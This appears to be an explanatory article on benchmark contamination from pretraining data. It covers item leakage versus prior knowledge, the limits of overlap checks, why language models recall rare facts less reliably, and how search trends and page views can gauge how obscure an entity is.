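# Choosing rare answer entities to reduce benchmark contamination from pretraining data

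## How a benchmark's answers get into a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with reference answers. Researchers give it to a language model, count the correct responses and compare the score with those of other models. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, one of the most widely used benchmarks, with 15,908 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law.

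Before any such test, the model's developer pretrains it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, mostly from the web, called the pretraining corpus. Four of the models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, were trained on a corpus of 22 trillion tokens.

Factual questions often ask about one entity (a particular person, place, work, organisation or event) and have another as the answer. These are the subject entity and the answer entity. Benchmarks and pretraining corpora both draw on the web, so a model may have learned the answers before it is tested. One precaution is to choose answer entities that people rarely write about, though how much this helps depends on how the answers would otherwise get into the model.

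### Routes into the training text

The simplest way for a benchmark's answers to get into a model is for the training data to include a copy of the benchmark. A benchmark is usually stored as a file in a public repository, where web crawlers collect it. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas et al., 2026) describes new benchmarks spreading quickly to other repositories, forums and derivative datasets, so a developer who excludes the original can still take in the copies. Copies also turn up in the smaller datasets that developers use after pretraining. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) reports that a dataset for training the open model Olmo 3 contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had reported scores on ZebraLogic, and has since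 fixed the error.

Single benchmark questions can enter training data when other documents quote them. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) traced one question from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, to a blog post that printed it as a sample without the answer. They traced another, from the science benchmark OpenbookQA, to a research paper that used it as a worked example and revealed the answer.

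Sometimes a benchmark and a training corpus share a source, even though nobody has copied the benchmark. Students collected the MMLU questions by hand from free material online, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, and crawlers can find the same pages. Xu and colleagues found an MMLU question on a website of multiple-choice questions in related fields. A shared source is easy to overlook. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), 175 of 450 logic test items (38.9%) overlapped with the training data because both came from the same pool of problems. The researchers had checked their other sources but skipped this one because they assumed it was only for evaluation.

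### Item leakage and prior knowledge

Suppose a benchmark contains the question "Who designed the lighthouse on the island of Varsey?", and the answer is Tomas Ekdahl. (The island, lighthouse and architect are invented.) A student uploads the benchmark to a code-sharing site, a crawler collects the page, and the question ends up in the training corpus with Ekdahl's name beneath it. This is item leakage, where the benchmark's own question appears in the training data, with or without its answer.

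Even if nobody copies the question, the corpus still contains a local history of Varsey and an obituary of Ekdahl, and both mention who designed the lighthouse. A model that learned the fact from those pages has prior knowledge. It gives the same answer as a model that saw the leaked question, so the score alone cannot separate the two cases. They need different remedies, because deleting every copy of the question from the corpus removes the leak but not the history or the obituary.

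Some researchers define contamination more broadly. *Excess Separability* (2026) counts the verbatim item, a paraphrase of it, later discussion of the benchmark, and the item's source document, even without a question attached. If the question writer had worked from Ekdahl's obituary, the obituary would be contamination by that definition. For someone building a benchmark, it is more useful to treat the obituary as prior knowledge, because handling the benchmark's files carefully won't remove it from the web.

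The distinction between training on a benchmark and training on its sources is less clear when a source contains both a problem and its solution. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, takes its tasks from bugs that programmers reported and fixed in public repositories. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes probes of three models from different companies. For certain tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text. The models may have trained on the benchmark's files or only on the repositories, but which one it was makes little difference to the score.

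Whether prior knowledge is a fault depends on what the benchmark is for. Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU to measure the knowledge that models acquire in pretraining, so a model that answers an anatomy question from what it learned in textbooks is using the test as intended. Leaked answers still spoil the result, because a model can repeat a stored answer without knowing any anatomy.

A test of search, by contrast, gives the model a search tool and questions whose answers it should have to look up. If the model has already learned the fact about Ekdahl, it can skip the search, or run one only to confirm its guess, and still get credit for a search skill it did not need. Tests of reasoning have the same problem when a model recognises the answer without working through the clues.

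The effect is large in practice. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six recent models without tools on questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of them, and even the lowest-scoring model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered 20.4%. These figures are generous because a question counted as answered if any of four attempts was right. The experiment did not separate prior knowledge from leaked items, but it shows that models can get a good part of a BrowseComp score without searching.

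### How common item leakage is

The broadest count of leaked items comes from Xu and colleagues. They built Infini-gram mini, an index that can find an exact string in tens of terabytes of text within seconds, and used it to search several corpora for the test items of 24 benchmarks. One corpus was DCLM-baseline, about 17 terabytes of public training data filtered from a decade of web crawls.

For each benchmark they took up to 1,000 test items. They cut the text of each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters, starting a new string at every word, and looked up each string in the corpus. If $S$ is the set of strings from one question, its overlap is

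$$\eta = \frac{\text{number of strings in } S \text{ that occur at least once in the corpus}}{|S|}$$

An item was "clean" if $\eta$ was below 20%, "suspicious" if it was at least 20% but below 80%, and "dirty" if it was 80% or more. For question-answering benchmarks, the search used only the question, because an answer may be a single letter or number that would match almost anywhere.

By this measure, 27.7% of the sampled MMLU questions were dirty in DCLM-baseline, as were 32.6% of those from ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. (The appendix counts 341 dirty items in 1,000, so the ARC-Challenge figure may be 34.1%.) Other benchmarks were far cleaner, and age seems to be part of the reason. GPQA had no dirty items in DCLM-baseline but four out of 448 in a web crawl from January 2025.

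Pretraining text can match a benchmark question without including its answer, so Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read the text around one match for each dirty item and sort the items into four types.

| What the corpus contains | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer, as in the benchmark | 82.6% | 58% |
| Question, with the answer in ordinary prose | 2.1% | 6.2% |
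| Question without its answer | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Chance match with unrelated text | 1% | 3% |

The percentages are shares of all dirty items across the benchmarks, and the published figures add up to slightly less than 100. If MMLU followed the average for DCLM-baseline, roughly 23% of its questions would appear in that corpus with their answers. The third row is probably somewhat too high, because GPT-4o-mini was given only about 850 characters of each document and would have missed an answer that came later.

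A dirty item shows that a corpus contains a matching page, but not that a particular model trained on that page or retained its contents. It takes very few pages to make an item dirty. When the K2 Team scanned its training data for *K2-Horizon*, matching documents made up at most 0.026% of any dataset, yet the team removed 88,625 documents. MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro accounted for 84.6% of the matches.

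Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, found a lower figure for MMLU with a weaker method. They searched the web for 513 of its questions and flagged the 13.8% whose result snippets contained both much of the question's wording and the correct answer. Five search snippets are a poor substitute for a training corpus, so the audit by Xu and colleagues deserves more weight. Xu and colleagues also maintain a public bulletin, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, which accepts new benchmarks for checking.

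### What overlap checks find and miss

The audit is a version of the standard n-gram overlap check. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive units of text, usually words or tokens. The checker puts the benchmark and the corpus into the same plain format, then lists every n-gram in the test questions, looks for those n-grams in each training document, and flags any overlap above a threshold.

Increasing *n* reduces accidental matches but makes a check more likely to miss copies with edited words. OpenAI used 13 words for GPT-3, and many later studies have done the same. The K2 Team used 8 tokens and gave rare n-grams more weight than common ones. *Excess Separability* warns that studies using different run lengths and different text cleaning are not directly comparable. Run length matters particularly for short factual questions. The Varsey lighthouse question has nine words, so it contains two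 8-word runs but no 13-word run. A 13-word check would miss it unless it made an exception for short items.

An overlap check can flag benchmark items whose answers haven't leaked. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) audited twelve benchmarks and found that nine matched the corpus in under 0.3% of their items. The other three, including MMLU, matched more often, but the researchers attributed the higher rates to passages shared by the benchmarks and the corpus, not to leaked answers.

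The rewordings that such a check misses are a more serious problem. "Which architect drew up the plans for Varsey's lighthouse?" means the same as the original question but shares no 8-word run with it. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the Olmo 3 training data for "semantic duplicates" of programming problems, items that differ in wording from a test problem but teach a model how to solve it. They then ran published decontamination methods over the pairs they had confirmed. A 13-gram check removed 6.09% of the pairs for the benchmark CodeForces and 0.10% for MBPP, and no single method removed more than 6.52%. These rates may be low partly because the Olmo team had already filtered its data, perhaps removing the easy cases. A programming problem also has many more equivalents than a question about one lighthouse. Even so, a clean result from such a check is almost no evidence that the training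 data is free of rewordings.

Translation defeats the method because an Arabic sentence has no words in common with its English original. In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) gave four small open models extra training that included Arabic translations of MMLU test questions, then tested them on the English originals. All four improved as the share of translated questions grew. Mistral rose from 57.7% to 69.0%, but Qwen only from 55.3% to 58.1%. Two tests that check a model's behaviour for signs of memorised English text mostly failed to detect the exposure. Deliberate extra training has a stronger effect than a stray translation in a web crawl, so the size of these gains should not be taken as an estimate for pretraining. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which presents a training corpus in 36 languages, dealt with the problem by checking the English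 documents before translating them.

Overlap checks are not designed to detect prior knowledge. Ekdahl's obituary need not share a long phrase with the question, and a checker that did flag it would be flagging an ordinary web page. Most developers also do not publish their corpora, so benchmark builders usually cannot check for overlap with the training data of the models that matter most.

### Rare answers and the other controls

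Choosing rare answers addresses prior knowledge, which overlap checks do not cover. Models recall a fact less reliably when fewer documents in the corpus state it, so if hardly anyone has written about Ekdahl, a model is less likely to know what he designed. LiveBrowseComp combined obscurity with recency by using facts from the previous 90 days and leaving out widely reported events. Every model tested scored below 2% without search, though the result does not show how much obscurity would have achieved alone. A rare answer does not protect against item leakage. Once the benchmark's file is in the corpus, Ekdahl's name appears beside the question, and that file may be the clearest statement of the fact in the training data. A model with web access might also find the file during the test.

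Other controls reduce the chance that a model trains on the test questions. A builder can keep the questions private and let a trusted third party run the tests, but Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that this makes the scores harder for outsiders to verify. Builders can also regularly replace the questions with fresh ones, though this takes a lot of work and makes scores hard to compare over time. If the questions have to be public, OpenAI suggests password-protecting the files so that crawlers cannot read them. Model developers can remove test items from their training data, as the K2 Team did for the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results, but any items their overlap check misses will remain. Builders can make that removal easier by putting a canary string, a unique marker, in every benchmark file so that developers know to leave the file out. In the discussion around *Reasons to care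 about canary strings*, a commenter with direct knowledge of Google's Gemini models wrote that Google filters out text containing benchmark questions whether or not the string is there.

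## Why models recall rare facts less often

### How a fact enters the weights

A language model stores everything it learns, including facts, in its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine which token it predicts next. In each step of pretraining, the model predicts the next tokens in some passages, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next tokens more likely. When one of the passages is Ekdahl's obituary, the adjustment makes his name a little more likely after text about the Varsey lighthouse. A single adjustment is usually too small for the model to produce the name later, so the fact has to appear again in training.

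Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, measured how many times a fact must appear in training before a model can recall it. They invented 20,000 people with six facts each, such as a birth city and an employer, and mixed their biographies into ordinary web text. Some people appeared once and others up to 256 times. Small models of about 40 million parameters rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall climbed from 20% to 80% as exposures rose from roughly 10 to 100.

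These numbers don't transfer to other models. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which models with 360 million parameters answered multiple-choice questions. Their accuracy rose steeply up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. Lu and Zhang also found that when they trained the same small model with less precise 4-bit numbers, its average prediction error on web text was only about 2% worse, but it needed 1.52 times as many exposures to learn a fact. Rare facts barely affect average error, so two models with similar average error can differ in how many obscure facts they know.

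Recall also depends on how varied the wording of the exposures is. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained on one repeated sentence did worse on new questions about the fact than models trained on restatements and question-answer pairs. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) reports that repeating the same text improved performance for about 20 exposures, then performance fell sharply, while paraphrases kept improving it until about 40. This benefit appeared only in models with at least 7 billion parameters, and it nearly vanished when each training step included a lot of other text, as it does in full-scale pretraining. Variety may therefore matter less than the number of exposures. Obscure facts tend to lack both, since the few websites that mention them may repeat the same text. For example, three websites that mention Ekdahl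 may all have copied the same obituary.

### Capacity, interference and forgetting

A model's parameters can store a limited amount of information, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times, but only 1 bit per parameter when each appeared 100 times. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) gives a higher estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could store about a tenth of a bit for each token of a 22-trillion-token corpus like the one used for K2-Horizon.

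Basareh and colleagues argue that the earlier experiments underestimate capacity because the training was too short and poorly tuned. They trained tiny one-layer models on up to 49,920 random facts, showing each fact as many as 40,000 times, and found that the model's width had to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. This is encouraging for common knowledge, but pretraining data won't contain 40,000 mentions of an obscure architect. For rare facts, the number of exposures probably limits recall more than the model's capacity does.

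Facts also interfere with one another because they share the same parameters. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, treat each fact as a direction in a space with $N$ dimensions. A model learns more facts than it has dimensions, so the directions must overlap. When the model looks up fact $i$, with direction $\mathbf{v}_i$, it gets

$$r_i = \lVert \mathbf{v}_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{k \neq i} \mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_k$$

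The first term is the signal for that fact, and the second is noise from all the other facts. The signal grows with the number of times the fact appears in training. Two random directions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a larger model has less noise. In this account, the model recalls a fact when its signal is stronger than the noise, so rare facts are the first it fails to recall.

Smith and colleagues did not look inside the models, so interference remains a theory, but the errors they saw fit it. When they asked the small model Qwen3 8B for scholarly references on 24 topics, it cited an author called Smith on every topic, apparently giving a common name in place of a rarer one.

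A model may also forget a fact between exposures. If two mentions of Ekdahl are a trillion tokens apart, training on the text in between adjusts the same parameters and can undo part of what the model learned from the first mention. It is unclear how much this contributes. Lu and Zhang spread each fact's exposures evenly over training and left forgetting out of their mathematical model, so their results cannot show how a long gap affects recall.

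### Recall and document counts

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) is the founding study of rare facts in real training data. The long tail is the many entities that people rarely mention or look up. The study examines whether a model's ability to answer a question depends on how many training documents are relevant to it.

They counted those documents with entity linking software, which finds names in text and matches each one to a database entry. "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri", for example, count as the same person. They ran it on 2.1 terabytes of text from five corpora, which took about three weeks on a 128-core machine. They then identified the entities in the questions and answers of two large question sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the subject entity is Dante and the answer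 entity is Florence. If a question named several entities, they used the one that appeared most often alongside the answer. A question's relevant document count is the number of training documents that mention both its subject entity and its answer entity.

A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. The researchers read one document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% of the documents had enough information to answer the question, while another 27% had something related. A count of 30 documents therefore includes about ten that state the fact.

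The researchers compared these counts with closed-book accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly without search, tools or documents. BLOOM-176B, then one of the largest open models, correctly answered 25% of TriviaQA questions with about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. Accuracy also rose with the number of relevant documents for smaller BLOOM models and the GPT-Neo family. All of these models are now far out of date, so their percentages are only of historical interest.

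Evidence suggests that rare questions are not inherently harder. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, and so did GPT-Neo models when the researchers gave them the right paragraph.

Kandpal and colleagues also tried counting only the documents that mention the subject, or only those that mention the answer. Both counts correlated with accuracy overall, but neither did among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. Accuracy depends on how often the corpus connects the subject and the answer, and a rare answer entity limits that number. If only six documents name Ekdahl, at most six can connect him with the lighthouse, however famous the lighthouse is.

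The counts were similar across the five corpora, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, even though different groups had collected the corpora in different ways. A benchmark builder who cannot see a company's training data can therefore learn something about it from counts in a public corpus.

To test whether the documents caused the difference in accuracy, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of filtered web pages. They then picked 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every relevant document for those questions, and trained the model again from scratch. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and about as badly on questions that had few.

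This is good evidence that training on documents about a fact helps a model recall it. But the deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, so part of its decline may be due to less training overall. The experiment also provides little evidence about the rarest facts, because the first model seldom recalled them, which left little room for a decline.

### Larger models reach rarer facts

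Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to match human accuracy on questions about rare facts. On Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose almost linearly with the logarithm of their size ($R^2 = 0.98$). Extrapolating this trend, they estimated that a model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match human accuracy, although the paper's introduction says one quadrillion ($10^{15}$). Either figure implied that models would not reach human accuracy on these questions in the foreseeable future.

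Recall has continued to rise with the logarithm of model size, but the forecast now looks much too high. Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 according to whether it was real, accurate and relevant. For 16 models of known size, the best fit was

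$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19)$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, $S$ is the number of published works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The fit explains 60% of the variation in quality.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic. (The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion.) The 50 trillion estimate is a twentieth of the lower figure from Kandpal and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and standards, but those differences probably don't explain all of a 20-fold gap.

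A larger model can offset rarity. In the equation, a tenfold increase in parameters raises the predicted score as much as a 1,600-fold increase in the number of published works on a topic. This ratio probably understates the effect of frequency, because a topic with more papers also has more facts to learn. Even so, if a benchmark builder chooses answers slightly too rare for one model to know, a model ten times larger will probably know many of them. Llama 3.1 also recalled less-cited papers at the larger size. The median citation count of the papers it recalled correctly was 2,419 with 8 billion parameters and 806 with 405 billion.

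Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used this relationship to estimate a model's size. The benchmark, released in April 2026 and since revised, has 1,400 questions about facts that a model cannot work out by reasoning, such as the year a museum opened or a computer scientist's field. Li drew the questions mainly from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and academic records. Li also had GPT-5 write questions, but about 82% of those were easy, whatever difficulty Li asked for.

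Li used six "landmark" models of increasing size to sort the questions into seven tiers of obscurity. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if the third landmark answers it correctly and the second does not. Li dropped the roughly 15% of questions that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong. After further checks on ambiguous names, 1,311 questions remained, and Li tested 201 models on them. Among 93 open models of known size, accuracy rose by 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, but the increase varied widely between tiers.

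| Tier | First landmark to answer | Gain per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 7.2 points |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.4 points |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 27.5 points |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 29.7 points |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | 22.4 points |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | 7.7 points |
| 7 | None | 2.2 points |

Most models already know the facts in the first tier, and most open models are too small to know many in the last two, so model size affects scores most in the tiers between. The strongest closed models do better on the last two tiers. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% on tier 6, compared with 16.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro without reasoning. The best models reached 22–28% on tier 7, though Li attributes some of that to lucky guesses and a few questions that were too easy for the tier.

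The results by tier are partly circular because Li defined the tiers by which models could answer, so larger models were bound to do better on the higher ones. Citation counts, an outside measure, do suggest that the tiers track obscurity. The computer scientists in tier 3 had a median of 6,859 citations, compared with 325 for those in tier 7.

### What predicts whether a model knows a fact

Li then compared the share of models that knew each fact with several popularity signals, which estimate how much text about an entity a model has seen. Across 557 questions from Wikidata, this share correlated with the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover the entity (its sitelinks) at $r = 0.502$. Across the 78 questions with data on English Wikipedia page views, it correlated with page views at $r = 0.774$. Squaring these correlations shows that sitelinks account for about 25% of the variation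 in the first set and page views for about 60% in the second. On the 78 questions, sitelinks explained nothing more once Li had taken page views into account. Page views look like the better signal, though 78 questions is a small sample.

Citations were a weaker guide to which computer scientists the models recognised. Together with the h-index, another measure of academic influence, they accounted for about 35% of the variation. No researcher with fewer than 50 citations had a recognition rate above 15%. But one with only 318, who was associated with the file-sharing system IPFS, had a rate of 69%, presumably because people write about IPFS widely outside academic papers. A benchmark builder who relied on citations alone would have classed this researcher as obscure. At similar citation counts, the models also recognised researchers with distinctive names about twice as often as those with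 common East Asian surnames.

Knowing an entity's name is also different from knowing a particular fact about it. Li compared questions that ask for the name of something with questions that ask when it was founded or opened.

| Wikipedia editions covering the entity | Name questions answered | Year questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 29.9% | 25.9% |
| 6–15 | 61.4% | 53.3% |
| 16 or more | 72.8% | 47.3% |

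The last row covers only 39 questions, so the drop in its right-hand column may be due to chance. The widening gap makes sense, though, because thousands of pages may name a famous bridge but few of them give the year it opened. The type of fact also matters. Models knew the founding years of journals about 20 percentage points more often than sitelinks would predict, and the founding years of towns 31 points less often. Li suggests that bibliographies repeat information about journals, whereas a town's founding date tends to appear in one section of its Wikipedia article.

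Facts about a famous subject can therefore be obscure, as Kandpal and colleagues' counts of paired entities would suggest. Conversely, an obscure architect may be known for only one building, so nearly every page that names him also names the building.

### Stored facts that models fail to retrieve

A model that gives a wrong answer may never have learned the fact, or may have learned it but failed to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. To test storage, they gave a model the Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer, and had it either continue the text or answer a question about what comes next. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage. The answer to two of them was the entity that comes second in the text, and the answer to the other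 two was the one that comes first. If the passage says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, the answer to the first pair is the club and the answer to the second pair is the band.

The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but, without reasoning, failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. The scoring accounts for part of this difference, because a model had to pass only one of the two storage tests but all four recall questions.

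Rare facts lagged behind popular ones much more in recall than in storage. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had stored, it could recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. When it could reason before answering, recall rose by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. Across the models designed for reasoning, reasoning first recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly.

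Reasoning helps models answer even questions with no steps to work through, such as "Who designed the lighthouse?" In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two causes. The first is the extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a set of difficult factual questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The gain stopped growing at around 2,000 tokens and then shrank. The second cause is that related facts act as cues. The researchers took the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest before the question. The model then recovered most of the benefit with reasoning switched off. A model that first lists other lighthouses from the same period might therefore recall the designer, Ekdahl. If it invents facts while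 reasoning, a wrong answer becomes more likely.

Longer reasoning does not always help models recall more. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked models to state everything they knew about an entity and scored the replies for accuracy and coverage. Raising the reasoning effort made almost no difference for GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 improved a good deal, mainly because it answered more often, leaving 90 of 500 entities blank at low effort and 15 at high effort. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that telling a reasoning model to think step by step added only about one point of recall, though further training could improve its access to stored knowledge. Reasoning about one specific question, as in a benchmark, may help recall more than open-ended requests or general advice to think step by step.

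Li also compared 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped in 18 pairs, and the average gain was 2.3 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on tier 6 rose from 16.5% to 46.4% with reasoning. On tier 7 the benefit disappeared, which suggests that the models had never stored most of those facts. The storage rates from Calderon and colleagues probably don't apply to facts this rare, because even their least-viewed facts came from Wikipedia. If the only source for the Varsey lighthouse is a local history, a model may not have stored any facts about it.

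### Low frequency is no guarantee

Models are less likely to recall rare facts, but they still recall some. BLOOM-176B, a weak model by current standards, answered a quarter of the TriviaQA questions that had about 10 relevant documents in its pretraining data. A benchmark builder's count of relevant documents can also be too low, because the corpus may contain the fact in another language or under a spelling that the entity linker missed. A model can sometimes infer an answer it never stored. In the experiment by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning models reached the right answer for 5–20% of the facts that had failed the storage tests, although some of those facts may have been stored.

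Declining to answer is also weak evidence that a model never learned a fact. On Li's tier 5 questions, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the time, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% of the time and had a much higher overall score. The newer model may well have learned as many of these facts and been trained to answer more cautiously. If so, a different prompt or a later version could produce answers that the model seemed not to have learned.

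A model can be likely to know some answers in a benchmark even if it is unlikely to know any particular one. Suppose a builder chooses 200 questions so obscure that a model has only a 5% chance of knowing each answer, and that these chances are independent. The model will know ten answers on average, and the chance that it knows none is $0.95^{200}$, or about 1 in 28,500. The builder cannot tell from document counts which answers the model knows.

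## Measuring how obscure an entity is: search trends, page views and text counts

Most pretraining corpora are private, so benchmark builders usually have to judge an entity's obscurity from popularity signals, such as how many people search for it or read its Wikipedia article. Most of these signals are free and quick to collect, but they measure different things, and any of them can be inaccurate for a particular entity.

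A signal that underestimates Tomas Ekdahl's fame does more harm than one that overestimates it. An underestimate leaves the benchmark with a question that models can answer from memory, while an overestimate only makes the builder drop a good candidate and pick another.

### What a Google Trends value means

Google Trends is a free service that charts how often people search for a term on Google, by region and over time. It does not give the number of searches. In its *FAQ about Google Trends data*, Google explains that it takes a sample of searches, divides the count for the term by all searches in the same region and period, and scales the results from 0 to 100. For a term $q$ in week $t$, the chart shows roughly

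$$\text{value}(q,t) = \text{round}\left(100 \times \frac{s(q,t)}{s_{\max}}\right)$$

where $s(q,t)$ is the term's share of all searches that week and $s_{\max}$ is the highest share that any term on the chart reached in any week.

Google Trends sets the highest point on every chart to 100, so an obscure architect charted alone peaks at the same score as the president of France. In *Basics of Google Trends*, a Google News Initiative lesson for journalists, readers extend the time range and then add a second topic, and the maximum moves each time. A "Google Trends score of 5" therefore can't be interpreted unless the benchmark builder also gives the region, the dates and the other terms on the chart.

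A single busy week can distort the comparison. Suppose a builder charts Ekdahl against a politician who resigned in March. Google Trends scores the week of the resignation as 100, the politician's ordinary weeks as 2 or 3, and every week for Ekdahl as 0. Because it rounds to whole numbers, a 0 can mean any search share below half a percent of the peak. If the politician had 100,000 searches in the peak week, Ekdahl could have had anywhere from none to almost 500 a week.

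Google Trends users can enter a term as a search string or choose a topic, which has an identifier in Google's entity database. Horta Ribeiro, Zannettou and colleagues used topics in *Can online attention signals help fact-checkers fact-check?* (2021), a study of search interest in false claims about COVID-19. The topic for hypoxia, for example, also covers searches for the Spanish "hipoxia" and the German "Hypoxie". Topics also include misspellings and alternative names, according to Google's *15 tips for getting the most out of Google Trends*.

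The choice between a search term and a topic in Google Trends matters for obscure people. The search term "Tomas Ekdahl" counts searches for every Tomas Ekdahl, including any footballer of that name, and misses people who type "Thomas". A topic avoids both problems, but Google may not have one for a little-known architect. Google Trends also can't measure interest in two topics together, such as Ekdahl and the Varsey lighthouse, which is a serious limitation because a model's recall depends on how often the two appear together.

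Collecting the data for thousands of entities is also awkward. Google began offering API access in July 2025, but only to a small number of testers. Urman, Hannák and Baumann (2026) still had no access when they wrote their paper on *GoogleTrendArchive*, so they built the archive from a related page, Trending Now, which lists searches that are rising suddenly and goes back only seven days. Their archive could help a builder exclude entities that were recently in the news, but it cannot help find obscure ones because those rarely trend.

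### Comparing entities through anchor terms

To rank many entities, a benchmark builder has to put them all on one scale. A search trends chart has room for only a few terms, and a famous term reduces the others to zero. The builder can solve both problems by linking charts through shared terms, called anchors.

Suppose that in one week entity A has half as many searches as entity B. On another chart, B is 2 where C is 100. A is then about 1% of C, because

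$$\frac{A}{C} = \frac{A}{B} \times \frac{B}{C} = 0.50 \times 0.02 = 0.01$$

Both charts show rounded values, so the result is only approximate.

| Comparison | Value shown | Possible true ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A as a share of B | 50 | 49.5–50.5% |
| B as a share of C | 2 | 1.5–2.5% |
| A as a share of C, through B | about 1 | 0.74–1.26% |
| A as a share of C, charted directly | 1 | 0.5–1.5% |

Rounding can change a displayed value $v$ by up to 0.5, a relative error of $0.5/v$. That is 1% for a value of 50 but 25% for a value of 2, so almost all of the uncertainty comes from comparing B with C. Adding a fourth term, D, between B and C would reduce it. If D is 20 on a chart where C is 100, and B is 10 on a chart where D is 100, then A lies between 0.92% and 1.09% of C. Every extra chart adds some error, so the best chain has few links and no very small values.

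Google Trends Anchor Bank (G-TAB), a method that Robert West published in 2020, automates this. As Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe it, G-TAB first builds an "anchor bank" for a country, a set of searches ranging from very common to rare, all calibrated against one reference search. It then compares each new search with the bank and expresses the result in units of the reference search. These units differ between countries, so Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also divided the results by search interest in the topic "Google", which is popular everywhere.

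Calibration cannot recover data that Google does not provide. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues requested 39 topics in each of 72 countries and received data for about 92% of the 2,808 combinations. The rest were missing because Google Trends sometimes returns nothing for topics with few searches. They had already dropped four countries, including South Korea, because the data were too noisy to build an anchor bank. Their topics included well-known ones such as alcoholic drinks and 5G, so a list of minor architects would probably have many more gaps. Google Trends can therefore help exclude entities that are too well known for a benchmark, but it cannot reliably rank the obscure ones.

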